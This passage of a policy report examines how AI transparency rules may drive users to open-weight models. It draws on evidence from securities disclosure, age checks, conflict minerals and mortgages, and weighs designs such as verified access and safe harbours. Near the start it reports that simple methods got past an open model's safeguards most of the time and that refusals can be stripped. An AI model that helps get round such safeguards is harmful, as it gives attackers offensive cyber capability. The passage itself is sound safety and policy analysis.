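Displacement matters more when people can do more harm with the models they move to. People began publicly disputing how much harm that is after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In April, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could build complete attacks on software with little help. GLM-5.3 can also do this, and anyone can download it.

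In work for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In simulated misuse, simple methods got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders can benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments regard open models as dangerous. However, its figures are consistent with the US government testing centre's view that users can remove an open model's refusals.

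Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, argued in early autumn that the fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, "an acceleration" but not "a step change in risk".

A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, along with several reported break-ins. Some people called it Black October. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous, and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment across the software industry. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe.

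Lambert was answering claims of different strengths. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Lambert considered this more reasonable, although so far the chaos had mainly affected companies that run large digital products. Some of Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered that the public and the federal government had understood it to be predicting one.

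Part of the disagreement is about how much an attacker must do to turn a software flaw into harm. Lambert points to the Firefox attack that Epoch AI produced with GLM-5.3, which would still require a criminal to set up a malicious website and get people with unpatched browsers to visit it. Each extra step gives defenders a chance to intervene. But automated tools are taking over more of these steps. In mid-2026 *Lawfare* wrote that attackers still could not hand a whole campaign to an open model. By November the NCSC was describing tools that search exhaustively, learn from failure and run cheaply at scale.

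The NCSC's evidence otherwise fits Lambert's description fairly well. The NCSC found that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be. Faster attacks can still do great damage to organisations that patch slowly. If an attacker who used to break into two companies a month now breaks into six, *u* is three times *r* without any new kind of attack.

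Restrictions on the strongest models may have limited the damage by giving defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before open models caught up, about five months after it was announced. Defenders had those months to repair flaws that GLM-5.3 might otherwise have helped attackers find. On this view, a restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone it excludes eventually gets an equivalent model, as long as defenders use the delay.

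The number of newly disclosed flaws cannot settle the dispute, because it rises whether defenders or attackers are finding more of them. A better measure would be the number and cost of successful attacks, grouped by the model used, but victims seldom know which model that was. Even Hugging Face, which had the attacker's full log and its own AI specialists, could not tell at first whether the intruder ran on a closed or an open model.

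## Disclosure and identity rules in other fields

Nobody has measured how many people leave an AI service because of a transparency rule, but researchers have measured similar departures in other markets. In the United States, small companies left a stock market after it began requiring financial reports, and visitors left adult websites that began checking ages. Studies of conflict minerals and mortgages also examine the effects of rules that cover only part of a market.

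### Small companies on the OTC Bulletin Board

Over-the-counter (OTC) shares trade through dealers instead of on an exchange. In the 1990s American dealers quoted prices for many of these shares on the OTC Bulletin Board or on a less regulated system called the Pink Sheets. A 1999 rule, phased in over the 12 months ending in June 2000, required every company on the Bulletin Board to file up-to-date financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or with its banking or insurance regulator. According to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), companies that did not file lost their place on the Bulletin Board, but dealers could still quote their shares on the Pink Sheets.

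Most companies that had not been filing reports left rather than start. According to *The Unexpected Benefits of Mandatory Disclosure* (Guttentag, 2015), about 2,600 left, 826 began filing, and 1,360 had already been filing. The companies that left were 76% of those that had to choose, or 54% if the existing filers are included.

Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied what happened to each group. The rule required nothing new of companies that had filed all along, but their shares rose (by 3.4%, in Guttentag's summary) and became permanently easier to trade, compared with those of small companies on Nasdaq. Bushee and Leuz interpret this as a benefit that spilled over from other companies' disclosure, since the Bulletin Board may have gained a better reputation once every company on it had to report. This interpretation depends on whether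 the two sets of shares would have followed the same path without the rule.

The other two groups did worse. Companies that began to file gained liquidity, meaning investors could more easily buy and sell their shares without moving the price. But their share prices fell around the rule's announcements, so investors apparently expected filing to cost the companies more than it was worth. Companies that moved to the Pink Sheets lost both liquidity and market value.

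This evidence does not measure total harm. *The Twilight Zone* (2017), a later study of OTC markets, found that liquidity falls and the risk of a sudden crash rises from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets, and from the Pink Sheets to the "Grey Market", where disclosure requirements are weakest. Shareholders of the 2,600 companies probably ended up in a worse market. But these companies had not been filing with the SEC before the rule, so investors lost no SEC reports when the companies left, and gained reports from 826 others. When a fraudster leaves a logged AI service, a record that would have existed is never made. The securities case therefore shows how many may leave, but understates how much information can be lost when they do.

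It is also unclear whether the most dangerous companies left. Jack Norberg, who ran a brokerage specialising in thinly traded shares, told the Los Angeles Times (*NASD to Begin Delisting Certain Bulletin Board Stocks*) that fraudulent companies would do whatever it took to keep their listings. A company that wants to sell worthless shares needs a respectable market. In the earlier model, its advantage *a* from the regulated market is large, so it accepts the burden. The dealers' association that ran the market disagreed and said the rule would protect investors.

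*Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity* describes how the private company that ran the Pink Sheets, then an opaque market, began in 2007 to classify companies by how much they disclosed. Liquidity changed afterwards, and some investors seem to have anticipated this, because share prices had already moved in the same direction. An unregulated market can thus develop some disclosure of its own if its customers value that disclosure.

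An older rule was harder to avoid. In 1964 Congress extended regular reporting to OTC companies above a certain size, measured by assets and number of shareholders, wherever their shares traded, so companies could not escape it by moving to another quotation system. Guttentag cites an estimate that the new filers' shares rose by between 11.5% and 22%. Other researchers doubt that the law caused the rise, because most of these companies already had to send audited accounts to their shareholders. The new filers were also larger, with a median market value of $68 million in 2015 dollars, against $36 million for the companies affected in 1999. Reporting costs a small company about as much as a larger one, so the burden is greater for the small company.

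The size effect matters for AI because the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to large developers. The Bulletin Board's exit rate would be more relevant to a law that required the same paperwork from every start-up. Even then, it would help predict the behavior of developers rather than users, because the companies on the Bulletin Board had to produce the reports themselves.

### Age checks on adult websites

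Unlike a publication duty, an identity check burdens the user. Louisiana began requiring adult websites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and by May 2026, 25 states had passed such laws. The laws generally apply to sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. Visitors typically have to show government identification or use a commercial verification service.

Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of these states, including adults, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Visitors who did not want to show identification therefore had well-known alternatives that did not require it.

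*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to estimate the effect of state age-verification laws. It used a synthetic control, which combines states without such a law to resemble the affected state before the change, and treats the later gap between the two as the law's effect. After three months, searches for the compliant site were 51% lower than in the comparison, while searches for the non-compliant site were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The team's 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, had estimated the drop for the compliant site at 46.6%. The results held up when the researchers repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices of method.

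The 51% fall in searches for the compliant site and the 48.1% rise for its rival don't show that nearly everyone switched, because each is a percentage of a different starting number. If the compliant site began with 100 searches and its rival with 60, the fall would remove 51 searches and the rise would add only 29. Google's public data measure relative interest, so they don't show how much use moved and how much stopped. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

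In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured site visits directly, using browsing records from about 550,000 American computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open. Unlike search data and ordinary traffic counts, these records show visits to a site even when the user hides their location with a VPN.

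Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites, with 49% of that time on sites that never complied. The table shows what happened to the other 2.39 minutes.

| Time on compliant sites before the restrictions | Minutes per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on compliant sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to non-compliant sites | 0.49 | 21% |
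| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

About four-fifths of the restricted activity therefore continued in some form. The leakage rate drops to 0.5 if it counts only the 0.98 minutes that left the compliant sites, because half of that time moved to a non-compliant site and half ended. These are shares of time rather than of people, and the VPN figure is inferred from visits that continued after the sites had closed to local users.

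Time on the top 25 sites fell by about 10% overall. If harm comes from viewing time, the laws reduced it unless non-compliant sites are much more harmful per minute. With a leakage rate of 0.5, a minute on a non-compliant site would have to do at least twice as much harm as a minute on a compliant one to cancel the gain. Brown and colleagues did not measure harm.

Almost all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers detected no shift to the thousands of smaller sites outside the top 25. This goes against the common fear that restrictions push people to fringe sites. People also did not return to their old habits during the nine weeks the study followed. Total time on adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month and by 0.50 in the second. Italian programmers, by contrast, seem to have found ways around the ChatGPT ban within days.

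The laws were aimed at children, but there is little evidence of how children responded, and the panel contains only adults. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers might also evade the checks easily. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without. Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, cites surveys in which minors use VPNs more than adults do, which, if accurate, means minors may be better than adults at avoiding the checks.

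Ford also found that VPN searches jumped by 47% in the week the checks began and stayed high for about 20 weeks. Britain has required age checks since 25 July 2025. The regulator Ofcom reported in *Online Nation* (2025) that daily VPN users there rose from about 650,000 before that date to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November, when about a third of the initial increase remained. The British figures count all VPN users, whatever their purpose.

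Because Pornhub blocked most states, these results mainly show the effect of restricting access. Louisiana is the best exception, because Pornhub stayed open there and checked ages with the help of a digital identity card that many residents already had. Its owner, Aylo, told Mashable that traffic from the state fell by 80%. A count based on location presumably misses Louisianans who used a VPN to appear elsewhere, so many of the missing visitors may have kept using the site. Aylo also has a reason to stress the damage, because it wants governments to move age checks from websites to phones and computers. Still, if the figure is roughly right, most visits stopped once Pornhub checked ages, even though the content remained available.

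This evidence is a warning for AI companies that plan to require identification from everyone, especially for conversations that people would find embarrassing. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of logging. Pornhub visitors in Louisiana have to prove their age before they can continue, whereas storing a chatbot user's conversations for 30 days doesn't change what the user sees.

### Conflict minerals

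Disclosure can also move harm from one place to another when buyers respond by leaving. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, requires companies that report to the SEC to investigate and disclose whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups that were taxing and robbing mines in eastern Congo, but the law did not ban anyone from buying the minerals.

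Many buyers avoided the region anyway, because buying elsewhere was simpler than tracing ore to its mine. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that the legislation increased looting of civilians and shifted militia battles towards gold-mining areas, which the policy hardly reached. They argue that a militia living off a mine has some reason to protect the people who work there, but that robbing villages becomes more attractive when the mine stops making money.

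*More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) extended the analysis to later years. It estimated that, in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before it took effect. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It associated the rule with a spread of violence around small, informal gold mines.

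Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They report that companies bought more responsibly over time and that conflict around the affected mines declined in relative terms.

Displacement makes a rule's effect harder to measure because it also changes the comparison group. Suppose that tin and gold areas each have 100 violent incidents a year, and a rule on tin moves 20 incidents from the tin areas to the gold areas. Tin areas then have 80 and gold areas 120. A study that uses gold areas as its comparison group would report that the rule reduced violence in tin areas by 40 incidents, although the total hasn't changed. Studies that compare AI users in regulated and unregulated countries could be wrong in the same way if users move between them.

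The timing also makes it hard to blame the early violence on disclosure itself. Congo's government suspended mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011, and the SEC did not adopt its detailed rule until August 2012. That violence came after the mining ban and a boycott, but before companies filed their first reports in 2014. An AI developer that had to document risky customers might likewise drop whole groups of them because that was cheaper than checking each one, and the disclosure duty would then restrict access.

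### Mortgage lending

The best estimate of how much of an unregulated sector's growth is explained by regulation comes from research on shadow banks, which are lenders outside bank regulation. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American home loans between 2007 and 2015, when shadow banks' share of new lending nearly doubled.

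Banks faced several new burdens in those years, including higher capital requirements, lawsuits over past mortgages and, for some, a change of supervisor. Buchak and colleagues found that banks cut lending most in the areas where these burdens were heaviest, and that shadow banks filled part of the gap. They then built a model of the market to separate the causes. In this model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%.

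Technology mattered partly because online lenders were convenient. Borrowers chose them even though they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other shadow banks, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Some borrowers would therefore have left the banks even without the new rules. Some of the growth in the use of open-weight models could likewise have happened without transparency rules.

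The 60% estimate should not be applied to AI transparency rules, because capital requirements make each loan more expensive for a bank, and a lawsuit can cost it far more than a filing. The estimate also covers only where the loans went and does not show whether the financial system became safer.

### Conditions that raise or lower leakage

In all four fields, some activity moved to places the rule didn't cover, but how much moved depended on what people found there and how hard those places were to reach.

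| Field | Substitute outside the rule | Effort of switching | Gain from staying | Power over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC shares | Clearly worse | Almost none; companies that did nothing lost their listing | Easier trading | Little needed, since the Pink Sheets were lawful |
| Adult websites | Nearly as good | A VPN or another web address | None for most visitors | Weak; the main owners are abroad |
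| Conflict minerals | Gold, which is easy to smuggle | Low for armed groups, high for miners | Access to cautious buyers | Weak in eastern Congo |
| Mortgages | Nearly the same loan | Low for a new borrower | Little for borrowers | Possible, but regulators chose lighter rules |

The quality of the substitute seems to affect how many leave less than it affects what happens to them afterwards. Three-quarters of the companies with a choice left the Bulletin Board for a worse market, the Pink Sheets, because filing would have cost them even more. For a scammer, an open-weight model is a close substitute, roughly as XVideos was for a Pornhub visitor. For a long attack on a well-defended network, it is a worse substitute, closer to the Pink Sheets.

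The effort of switching depends on what happens to people who do nothing. A company that ignored the 1999 rule was removed from the Bulletin Board within a year, so part of the 76% may reflect inertia. A Pornhub visitor in Texas who did nothing saw no videos. Under a logging or watermarking duty, a user who does nothing keeps the same chatbot, which is a good reason to expect much lower departure rates for AI transparency rules than in either of those cases. Someone planning a crime is less likely to be passive, though, and can open an account with a company that hosts open models almost as easily as a Pornhub visitor can type another address.

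AI users also have less to gain than companies from staying where disclosure is required. Disclosure made shares easier to trade, so companies recovered some of what it cost them. According to research that Guttentag cites, young companies' costs of going public did not fall when Congress relaxed their disclosure requirements in 2012, and their average first-day jump in share price rose from 14.5% to 24%. A company that sold $100 million of shares at the typical discount gave up about $24 million in value to the buyers instead of $14.5 million, perhaps because investors wanted compensation for knowing less. A chatbot user gets no such return from a log, which mostly benefits possible victims, who have no say in which model the user picks.

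AI may be the field where regulators have the most trouble reaching outsiders. The owners of XVideos and XNXX are in the Czech Republic, but they are identifiable companies, and Florida has since sued over their sites. Hosts of open-weight models are similarly exposed to lawsuits, but a copy on someone's own computer has no operator to sue. The nearest equivalent is gold, which armed groups could carry across a border and sell without papers. Model weights are even easier to move because copying them leaves the original in place.

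The four fields also differ from AI in how unevenly the harm is spread. Among devices that visited adult sites, Brown and colleagues found that the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13, so the heaviest third accounted for about 95% of the viewing time. Total time could therefore fall by only 10% even if a large number of light users gave up, because a small number of heavy users carried on. AI misuse is probably concentrated too, but not necessarily among the heaviest users, which is another reason total usage could hide the departures that matter most.

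## Rule designs that limit displacement

In other fields, rules displaced the most people when they required users or companies to do something burdensome and left a close substitute uncovered. A regulator designing an AI transparency rule can address both causes by putting the burden on developers, giving users a reason to stay, and extending the rule to the services they would switch to. It can also prepare for the harm that some people will do after switching anyway.

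### Duties on developers, set by capability

Users have no reason to leave compliant developers over a duty that places no burden on them. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models put the work on developers, so the user's burden *t* stays close to zero. Deciding which developers to cover is harder, because a rule for closed models alone would leave out capable open-weight ones.

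Training compute is the usual test for which models face heavier duties, but it doesn't always match a model's dangerous abilities. Suppose a closed model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and can't exploit software flaws, while an open-weight model took 8 × 10²⁴ and can. The EU's threshold would put only the closed model in the class with heavier duties, unless the Commission noticed the open one and decided to add it. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) proposes attaching controls to specific dangerous abilities found in tests, such as consistently producing working attacks on critical flaws. Under that approach, only the open-weight model would have the extra duties.

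The main objection is that open-weight developers cannot meet many safety duties. De Gregorio lists usage limits, access controls, watermarks and monitoring among the measures that stop working once people run the model themselves. A law requiring developers to control later use would in effect forbid them to release weights, and researchers and small companies would also lose access to the model. Legislators can avoid this by asking open-weight developers only for work they can finish before release.

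A developer can still test the model without its refusals, since some users will remove them, and delay the release if the results are alarming. It can also give defenders the model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. De Gregorio suggests labelling the offensive abilities that testing finds, and keeping the most sensitive components behind an identity check while the rest stays open, though splitting a model this way is technically difficult. Models predictably learn offensive skills from the relevant literature, so a developer could leave some of it out of the training data, though this would make the model less useful to security researchers who want those skills. Criminals can use the labels to choose which model to download, so a developer might give the details to regulators and defenders and publish only a summary.

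People who modify a model need a different test, based on the change itself. It could cover anyone who publishes a copy with much weaker safeguards or new dangerous abilities. The European Commission's threshold is a third of the original training compute, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is more than most organisations can afford. But removing safeguards often takes very little compute, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's test therefore covers a company that greatly extends a model for its own industry, but not a person who publishes a copy that no longer refuses anything.

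Williams and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, some requirements on the original developers, and duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They worry that regulating modifiers directly would burden a very large and varied group. Over 170,000 models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen, so a duty that covered only 1% of them would still give a regulator over 1,700 models to check. However, an original developer can limit modifications mainly while it hosts the model itself. For open weights, a narrow duty on people who publish dangerous copies is probably necessary, though it would miss copies that people modify and keep private.

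### Verified access

Verified access addresses displacement caused by refusals by relaxing a provider's safeguards for people who show who they are and why they need the help. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on the company's general models block most cyber work because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

Anthropic reorganised its programme into three tiers in October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now run as Daybreak, has two tiers. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

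| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | None; reviewed with the US government |
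| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Similar to Defense Access | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised security tests | None stated |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies applying for Red Team Access face much stricter requirements. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show certifications, public work or a redacted report. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

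Two accounts from before the October changes describe the process for individuals. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes applying after Claude's safeguards interrupted a session that involved nothing obviously offensive. The application required an ID check, a description of the work and public evidence, for which van de Meer used the blog and public profiles. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that another researcher got approval within three hours and suggests that public work tied to a specific organisation helped applicants. That would make approval harder for a beginner or someone whose work is confidential.

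Even a fast review is too slow during an attack. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse their intruder's activity within hours, so with a two-day wait they would have turned to an open model anyway. Verified access keeps such defenders on regulated models only if they apply before an attack.

Both programmes exclude some honest users. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Individuals also can't apply for Red, which users need to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic includes its strongest Mythos models in every tier but limits individuals to defensive work, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for authorised tests still has a reason to use an open model. Security consultants need separate approval from Anthropic to use the programme for clients.

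The gaps in access have narrowed. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes excluded medium-sized software companies, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. All three groups can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes another route, in which vetted security companies use the restricted models for organisations without their own cyber AI programme.

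Programmes that give academics access outside security have a similar problem. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. The public terms of eight or nine did not set out a clear path from award to intended use for someone without an institution. Seven reported no measure of use or outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether the people they admit stay with the regulated models.

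The strongest objection to verified access is that a criminal can steal or rent a verified account, which is worth more than an ordinary one. Anthropic requires extra login security and makes organisations replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, so a thief who copies a key can use it for a week at most. OpenAI prohibits resale and has withdrawn access from individual accounts affected by an error in its verification process. Neither company can rule out misuse by a dishonest employee at an approved firm, but records make it easier to investigate. Anthropic requires data retention for members unless they qualify for an exemption, and OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention.

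Verified access mainly retains users who were never dangerous, so it hardly changes the number of risky users who leave, *D*. It helps by better equipping defenders, who reduce the harm that attackers can do with any model.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour legally protects people and companies that follow stated conditions. It addresses the fear that what they disclose will be used against them. A security researcher who risks prosecution for reporting a flaw has a reason to stay quiet and to work on a model that keeps no records.

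In July 2026 the American intelligence agency NSA (2026) and partners in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands published guidance on programmes for receiving such reports. A July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) called it close to an international consensus but pointed out that it changes no law under which a researcher could be prosecuted. A company may decide not to sue because of the guidance, but a prosecutor could still bring charges.

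Ball proposes a safe harbour in which government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from civil claims for damages when customers misuse their models. Joining would be voluntary, so this protection would have to outweigh the burden of oversight, much as easier trading gave some companies a reason to stay on the OTC Bulletin Board.

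Under the scheme, victims would lose a way to get compensation, but developers would remain liable under consumer protection and civil rights law. Certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient, though Ball would have the government oversee them and includes safeguards against this. The scheme would probably still attract closed developers more than open-weight ones, because it is meant to encourage monitoring of use, which Ball acknowledges is often infeasible for open models.

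### The same duty for rivals at the same time

If a law binds all large developers from the same day, customers can't avoid its requirements by switching to a closed rival, as they could when Anthropic introduced its retention rule and its text watermark. It also removes a developer's fear of losing customers by going first.

The EU's marking duty applied at first only to newer generators, because older ones had until December to comply. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites the law firm Morgan Lewis, which notes that newer generators got no such transition. For four months, a user who wanted unmarked pictures could lawfully choose an older generator. The transition gave existing providers time to adapt but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

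A common date also makes open-weight models more attractive to anyone determined to avoid the duty. Legislators can reduce this effect by covering companies that host open-weight models as a service. Most users of the largest models need such a host, so only those who have enough hardware or will accept a smaller model would avoid the duty.

### Representatives and market access

A developer abroad can ignore a duty if regulators can't contact or punish it. The EU AI Act requires many foreign model providers to appoint a representative, which gives the regulator someone to contact. The threat of losing European customers gives the developer a reason to respond.

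The Commission began to use its powers soon after it got them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expected providers to have a representative and documentation ready. Mätzler's firm sells representation services, so it benefits if developers take the representative requirement seriously. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that several dozen companies received requests.

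*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes EU requests to more than 30 providers. One set covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency and went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks or published no training summary. Several large Chinese developers had published no summary by early August, so they would fit the second group. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer received a request or replied.

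KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, so the threat concerned companies that already cooperate with the EU.

Enforcement capacity is limited. Based on the staffing figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that handles advanced models has about one employee for each provider asked for information. National authorities deal with many of the companies that use AI, but 高 reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resources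 of enforcement.

Italy's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that restricting market access can block an app but not the spread of model weights. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, recounts that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights, and investigations in 13 jurisdictions did not change that. CEPS concludes that the AI Act's text already reaches foreign developers, but a developer's representative cannot control copies of the weights.

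That objection is stronger for individuals than for businesses. A bank cannot easily build a product on a model that regulators have banned, and a European hosting company could lose its customers by offering one. A ban could therefore greatly reduce lawful use while having almost no effect on the riskiest users. This is a reason for regulators to make market access conditional on foreign developers providing documents and safety tests, which benefits everyone who uses their models, and to ban only the models of developers that refuse.

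### Shared control points

Rules can also place checks at points shared by several routes to risky use, so that a person who changes models still encounters the same check. Curl and Rozenshtein map the possible targets, from chip manufacturers to end users, and warn that interventions become blunter the further they are from the final use.

| Control point | What passes through it | What avoids it |
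|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Hosted open-weight models, models on rented chips, many offshore services | Models on the user's own hardware |
| Model-hosting sites | The first download of most open-weight models | Earlier downloads, private copies, resold access |
| Payment services | Underground subscriptions, resold access, paid offshore services | Free models, stolen accounts, many cryptocurrency payments |
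| DNA-synthesis orders | Attempts to order dangerous genetic material, whichever model helped | All non-biological misuse, and synthesis in a person's own laboratory |

Cloud companies already know who pays them, but American export rules barely require them to check how customers use advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that, as of July 2026, those rules did not directly regulate cloud access. The US Commerce Department could restrict cloud use through individual chip export licences, and a proposal in Congress would let it regulate remote access where national security is at stake.

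A check on every cloud customer would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 misuse AI. A check that catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 80 misusers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company checks only the 5,000 customers who rent enough chips for the largest models, and 20 of them are misusers, it would flag 16 misusers and about 50 others. The narrower check misses the 80 misusers who rent fewer chips, but investigators can realistically follow up on its results, and it invades far fewer people's privacy.

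CEPS proposes legal duties on hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face because so many model files pass through them. California's AB 853 will impose one such duty from January 2027. The objection is that people will share the files elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. Duties on all large hosts at once would make that harder but could not cover private copies.

Payment companies can force quick changes, as they did at Civitai, but they are poor judges of what is legal. A company that fears fines may cut off lawful security researchers or adult artists along with criminals, and those customers may then move to less visible services. Requiring payment companies to cut off only services that a court or regulator has identified as illegal would reduce that risk.

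DNA-synthesis companies are a more precise control point. Many already compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms and check their customers. These checks work equally well whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so they give nobody a reason to switch models. But a single company that skips them can undo much of the others' work.

Some uses pass through none of these points. A person with a small model already on a home computer can write harassing messages, make an intimate deepfake of a classmate, or draft phishing emails without paying anyone or contacting a host. Regulators can still act on the steps that follow. A phishing campaign needs an email service and usually a way to collect money, so banks may stop the fraud without knowing AI was involved. A deepfake sent privately to a few people offers almost no such opportunity.

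### Preparing defences before open models catch up

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos in an attempt to use the capability lag for defence. By October the project had helped find more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* see repairs as the bottleneck. Suppose defenders know of 100,000 flaws, can repair 10,000 a month, and have five months before attackers get an equivalent model. Half the flaws will still be open when attackers get it. Finding another 100,000 flaws would not close any of the original ones sooner, but doubling the repair rate would close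 them all in time.

CEPS raises a different objection, that the delay helps only those who get early access. Glasswing's early members included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's own cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place. Small organisations that patch slowly are often the easiest targets. Anthropic has since begun offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to critical infrastructure operators. The scans help small organisations indirectly because most software depends on shared open-source code, but each organisation still has to install the repaired version.

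Preparation can also extend beyond the lag. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish measures that strengthen defence from those that weaken offence. The argument for putting defence first is that it works against every model, including those already on private computers, and does not require a regulator to know who is using which model. In the earlier example where monitoring had no effect, displacement raised harm from 1,000 units to 1,040. Better defences that prevented 10% of all harm would reduce it to 936, even if none of the users who had left came back. Preventing about 4% would offset the displacement.

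This argument is strong for cyberattacks, since good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November. But the threat may be changing. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

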